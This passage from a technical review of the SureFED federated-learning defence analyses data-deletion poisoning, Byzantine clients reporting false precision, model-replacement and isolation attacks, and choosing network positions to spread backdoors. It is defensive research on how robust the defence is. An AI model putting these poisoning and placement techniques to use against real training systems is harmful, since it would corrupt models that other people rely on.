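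Byzantine clients can write any variance they like, but an attacker may also tamper with an honest client's posterior through its data. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, developed attacks that only delete or repeat genuine records. If record $x_l$ ends up in the dataset $r_l$ times, the posterior becomes

$$p_r(w \mid D) \propto p(w) \prod_l p(x_l \mid w)^{r_l} .$$

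The attacker chooses a target distribution and, within a budget of changes, looks for the whole numbers $r_l$ that bring the posterior closest to it. Because the target is an entire distribution, it specifies the victim's uncertainty as well as its conclusions. Carreau and colleagues found that modest changes could substantially alter the posterior, and that the attacker could corrupt chosen conclusions while barely affecting others. They assumed that the attacker knows the victim's model and data, and that the victim computes its posterior by sampling. Their work doesn't establish how well the attack would work against variational inference in a federation.

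The hospital example suggests that a little tampering might be enough to defeat the screening. The hospital has 3,600 readings for $a$, each with a noise standard deviation of 3. If an attacker deletes the highest 5% of them, the hospital's estimate falls from 2.0 to about 1.67, a shift of more than six posterior standard deviations, while its stated uncertainty hardly changes. The hospital would then accept an attacker who sends 1.6 and reject honest neighbours who send 2.0.

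Changing the uncertainty is harder here, since doubling the standard deviation would require deleting three-quarters of the records. False labels can't change it in linear regression with a known noise level, because the posterior variance doesn't depend on the labels, but they can in a neural network.

SureFED assumes that an honest client's local model is clean, so it has no defence against an attacker who adds false records to that client's training data or deletes real ones. A bounded loss reduces the effect of false records but not of missing ones. An access log that nobody can edit would reveal deletions. A client could also treat it as a warning if nearly all its neighbours fail the screening test, but acting on that warning would bring back the assumption of an honest majority.

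Scarce data are a more ordinary problem. The average MNIST client had 101 images for a network of 98,000 parameters, or about 970 parameters per image. For most parameters, the posterior and the tolerance must therefore depend heavily on the prior.

Heydaribeni and colleagues stop training the local model when its accuracy starts to fall, to avoid overfitting, and the accepted range then stops narrowing. But a fixed bias in a compromised neighbour's labels becomes detectable only once the posterior standard deviation has shrunk far enough. A bias half as large takes about four times as much data to detect, and a client with a hundred images may stop training long before the bias becomes detectable.

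The obvious remedy is more data, which clients that trust one another could get by training a shared reference model. A regional hospital group could train one jointly and exclude all outside updates, but each hospital would then depend on every other member being honest.

### Honest clients that reject one another

Heydaribeni and colleagues describe SureFED as "well-suited for non-IID settings". This claim is easiest to defend when clients have data about different parameters but share the same true parameter values, though even then honest clients can reject one another.

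Suppose both clients are honest, but the specialist has only 400 patients with the common symptom, so its standard deviation for $a$ is 0.15. Its estimate of $b$ is about 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2. When the ordinary hospital sends $b = 0$, that value is ten standard deviations from the specialist's estimate, so the specialist rejects the whole model, including the good estimate of $a$. The ordinary hospital accepts values of $a$ only within 0.1 of its own. The specialist's noisier estimate falls outside that range about half the time, and the hospital then rejects the specialist's model and loses its good estimate of $b$.

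If the ordinary hospital does accept the specialist, its social model moves to $b \approx 2$ and the specialist can accept it in the next round, which ends the deadlock. Screening parameters separately would prevent the deadlock, since each hospital could take the estimate it lacks.

A more serious problem arises when honest clients have different true values. Suppose two hospitals use slightly different equipment, so that their data imply $a = 2.0$ and $a = 2.2$. With 400 patients, a hospital's standard deviation is 0.15 and the other hospital's value passes. With 3,600 patients, it is 0.05 and the same value is four standard deviations away. With $\kappa = 2$, rejection begins at about 900 patients. More data can therefore make a hospital reject an honest neighbour it previously accepted, because the tolerance shrinks while the offset $b_i$ between honest clients stays the same. A minimum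 tolerance for each parameter would prevent this, but it would also permanently allow attackers to deviate by that amount.

Clients with different labels may fare even worse. If a client has no images of 7s, every training image lowers its network's output for 7, because the correct answer is always another digit. The local model may therefore become confident in the wrong values, rather than just uncertain about 7s, and reject the neighbours that could correct it. SureFED's experiments didn't test this.

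A client can't judge updates to parameters it has no evidence about. Even if both it and a compromised neighbour have data about some of the same parameters, a Byzantine client that writes its own updates could copy the expected values for those parameters and change only the ones its victim knows nothing about. Clients could counter this by asking several independent specialists for confirmation, if the network has them.

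### What a client can check and what it can learn

These difficulties have a common source. Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, divide most defences into those that judge updates by their distance from a reference and those that judge them by their behaviour on data. They argue that a distance test loose enough to let a client learn from others must also permit manipulation of about the same size, because distance doesn't indicate intent. For behavioural tests, such as loss on local data, they prove that the more a client could learn from others' updates, the less able it is to evaluate them.

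SureFED is a distance test in this sense because, for one client in one round, the largest ratio in the measurement above is a distance that weights some parameters more than others. Uncertainty gives the accepted region a better shape, narrow for $a$ and wide for $b$. But a region wide enough for the hospital to learn a correction of up to 3.0 in $b$ from a specialist also lets an attacker mislead it by up to 3.0.

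SureFED's separate reference prevents the cumulative drift that can occur in BALANCE, but it also limits how much honest clients can learn from one another.

Collaboration still has value despite the conflict, because honest clients also help one another by averaging out noise, even on parameters they all know fairly well. Whether this benefit outweighs the harm depends on the attackers' share of the weight.

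### When a client does better alone

Take one parameter and suppose the client's local estimate has a typical (root-mean-square) error of $\sigma$, as its posterior claims. Suppose also that it accepts enough honest peers for their average to be almost exactly right. Attackers who know the local estimate place their value at the edge of the range, $\kappa\sigma$ away. If they hold a share $p$ of the weight, the typical error after averaging is

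$$p\,\sigma\sqrt{1 + \kappa^2} .$$

The client does better alone when this exceeds $\sigma$, which happens when

$$p > \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \kappa^2}} .$$

The break-even share is 45% for $\kappa = 2$ and 24% for $\kappa = 4$. With 40% attackers and $\kappa = 2$, as in the main experiments, the error would be $0.89\sigma$, so collaborating would barely help. An attacker who gains 98% of the weight by claiming false precision would raise the error to $2.2\sigma$. These figures are a worst case, since real attackers would have to estimate each client's local model, but they show that a compromised majority could still do harm even if SureFED withstands it as claimed.

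*Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (2024) studies how much clients should collaborate, using a parameter $\lambda$ that ranges from training alone to full collaboration. More collaboration reduces the error from having little data but increases the error that attackers can cause, so the best $\lambda$ falls as the share of attackers rises and as honest clients' gradients differ more. When those differences aren't negligible, full collaboration under attack is worse than training with a well-chosen $\lambda$ and sometimes worse than training alone. If the local task is simple enough, training alone is often better.

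Each SureFED client already trains two models, one on its own data alone and one that also uses other clients' updates. A client could test both on its own held-out data, then predict with the better one or a mixture of the two. However, clients may have too little data for a reliable test. MNIST clients had 12 test images on average, so a single image changes the measured accuracy by about eight percentage points. Testing on clean images also can't reveal a backdoor.

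### Different models for different neighbours

A server normally sends every client the same model. In a peer-to-peer network, a Byzantine client can send each neighbour a different model, and it also sees its neighbours' individual models. *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* (Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso, 2023) presents two attacks that use these abilities. One replaces every honest client's model with one the attacker chooses, and the other isolates a single victim so that it no longer learns from the other clients.

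The attacks were tested on self-centred clipping, in which each client limits how far a neighbour can shift its model. Eight honest clients and one attacker trained on MNIST, with the data divided by class. The torus network is a grid whose edges wrap around, and the dumbbell network is two groups joined by a thin connection.

| Accuracy after 300 rounds (%) | Torus | Dumbbell |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.0 | 80.8 |
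| Model replacement, all honest clients | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Isolation, the victim | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| Isolation, other honest clients | 49.4 | 35.3 |

Raynal and colleagues found that one attacker among nine clients reduced the whole network to guessing. Choosing the clipping radius with knowledge of which clients were honest, which no real client has, raised the victim's accuracy to only 15% on the torus and 24% on the dumbbell. However, they assumed an unusually well-informed attacker that knew every message in the network.

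They conclude that decentralised learning is always less robust than learning through a server, regardless of how the clients connect or which robust rule they use. That comparison assumes an honest server, which some federations lack.

SureFED should resist complete replacement better than clipping does, because neighbours can't change a client's local model. But an attacker could target a different point in the range each neighbour accepts, and could gain most of the weight by reporting false precision. No published experiment has tested this.

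Clients could require each sender to commit publicly to one model before sending it, much as SketchGuard does, and then compare what they received. This prevents a sender from giving different clients different models, but an attacker could still send the same well-placed model to all of them. It also takes extra communication. Raynal and colleagues likewise find that narrowing the gap to server-based learning requires sacrificing efficiency and restricting how clients connect.

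### Choosing which clients to compromise

An attacker may also choose its place in the network. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, scored sets of clients by how much of their influence would reach honest clients through repeated averaging within a given number of rounds. The score accounts for influence over several hops and for overlap between attackers, so the highest-scoring set can differ from the set of clients with the most connections.

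In the experiments, 5 of 50 clients were compromised and used to plant a backdoor in a network trained on IID MNIST data with plain averaging. In a graph with a dense core and a sparse periphery, the backdoor succeeded on 17% of triggered images when the attackers were chosen at random and on 61% when they were chosen using the score. In a graph with a few highly connected hubs, the figures were 20% and 60%. The attackers' position mattered much less in regular graphs of small, tightly connected groups, where random placement already reached about 40%.

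Gabrielli and Tolomei also repeated a test of BALANCE with 20 clients, changing only which four were malicious. Placing the malicious clients by score instead of in their original positions raised backdoor accuracy from 39.2% to 99.8% on a random graph and from 16.0% to 82.4% on a ring. Backdoor accuracy was sometimes higher with BALANCE than with plain averaging.

The effect of placement is clear because nothing else changed. The figures are weaker evidence against BALANCE with its default settings, because the test started the acceptance radius at 150% of the length of the client's model instead of 30%, and clients gave their own model a weight of only a quarter when averaging instead of half. A radius that wide would accept even an all-zero model for about the first four-fifths of training.

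SureFED's tests don't cover attackers placed where they can do the most damage, because the networks were so densely connected that position hardly mattered. SureFED might limit the spread of a backdoor, since each honest client along the backdoor's path checks it against a separate local model. Testing SureFED on sparse graphs with attackers in the worst positions would show whether it does.

The attackers in this study knew the network's connections, which never changed. Hiding the connections or changing them regularly would make attacks harder to plan, and SureFED allows for changing networks. A more reliable precaution is to limit how many unvetted neighbours each honest client has, though an open network may have no way to vet them.

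### Computing and communication costs

A SureFED client trains two Bayesian networks, each with a mean and a standard deviation for every parameter. It stores four numbers per parameter, where an ordinary client stores one, and has to train both networks until the local model stops. Heydaribeni and colleagues list their hardware (four graphics cards with 12 gigabytes of memory each) but report neither running times nor traffic. The closest measurement is from Jamoussi and colleagues, who found that rounds took longer with more Bayesian layers, but it covers only one model per client.

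Clients send only the social model, but this still doubles the size of each message. With 32-bit numbers, the MNIST network takes 0.78 megabytes instead of 0.39. In a complete network of 50 clients, each client would receive 38 megabytes per round, or about 307 gigabytes if training ran for the full 8,000 rounds. Exchanging ordinary networks at the same rate would require half as much data. Both totals are very large for a task with about a hundred images per client.

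Comparing short summaries before downloading models, as SketchGuard does, would be difficult in SureFED. The summaries preserve the overall distance between two models, but SureFED checks whether any single parameter is out of range. Exchanging models less often is a simpler way to reduce traffic. SureFED clients trained on only 25 images between exchanges, and doing five times as much local training per exchange would cut traffic to a fifth for the same total training. However, clients' models would drift further apart between exchanges, so honest peers might fail the test more often.

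### The cost to privacy

Like other defences that examine individual updates, SureFED conflicts with privacy, and the variances clients report reveal even more than the parameters do. If the specialist reports a precision (inverse variance) of 25 for $b$ in the first round, a neighbour who knows the prior and the noise level can work out that the specialist has about 220 patients with the rare symptom. Revealing only a combined model would hide this, but clients would then have no individual updates to screen.

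*Privacy-Preserving Aggregation for Decentralized Learning with Byzantine-Robustness* (Ghavamipour, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this conflict by screening updates without revealing them. In its protocol, SecureDL, each client splits its update into random-looking shares. The clients use these shares to jointly compute the updates' cosine similarities and lengths, exclude harmful updates and learn only the combined result. Ghavamipour and colleagues report high accuracy even when 80% of clients are Byzantine. Attackers can still hide harmful changes perpendicular to the reference direction, as they can in FLTrust.

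SureFED's test would take far more work to compute on secret-shared numbers. Adding such numbers needs no communication, but comparing them needs a special protocol with its own preparation. Checking 49 neighbours on 98,000 parameters would take about 4.8 million comparisons per client in each round.

Xia and colleagues faced a similar restriction in the server-based setting. Their scheme allows only polynomial scoring functions, because clients can compute those on shares, and SureFED's yes-or-no limit is not a polynomial. In their version with perfect privacy, each client's communication grows with the cube of the number of clients, and in part with the fourth power, so doubling the number of clients multiplies each client's traffic by at least eight. A second version needs much less communication but requires a trusted third party once, before training starts.

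For SureFED, a smooth penalty on large disagreements might be easier to compute privately than 98,000 separate limits, but it would be a different test, and SureFED's experimental results wouldn't carry over to it.
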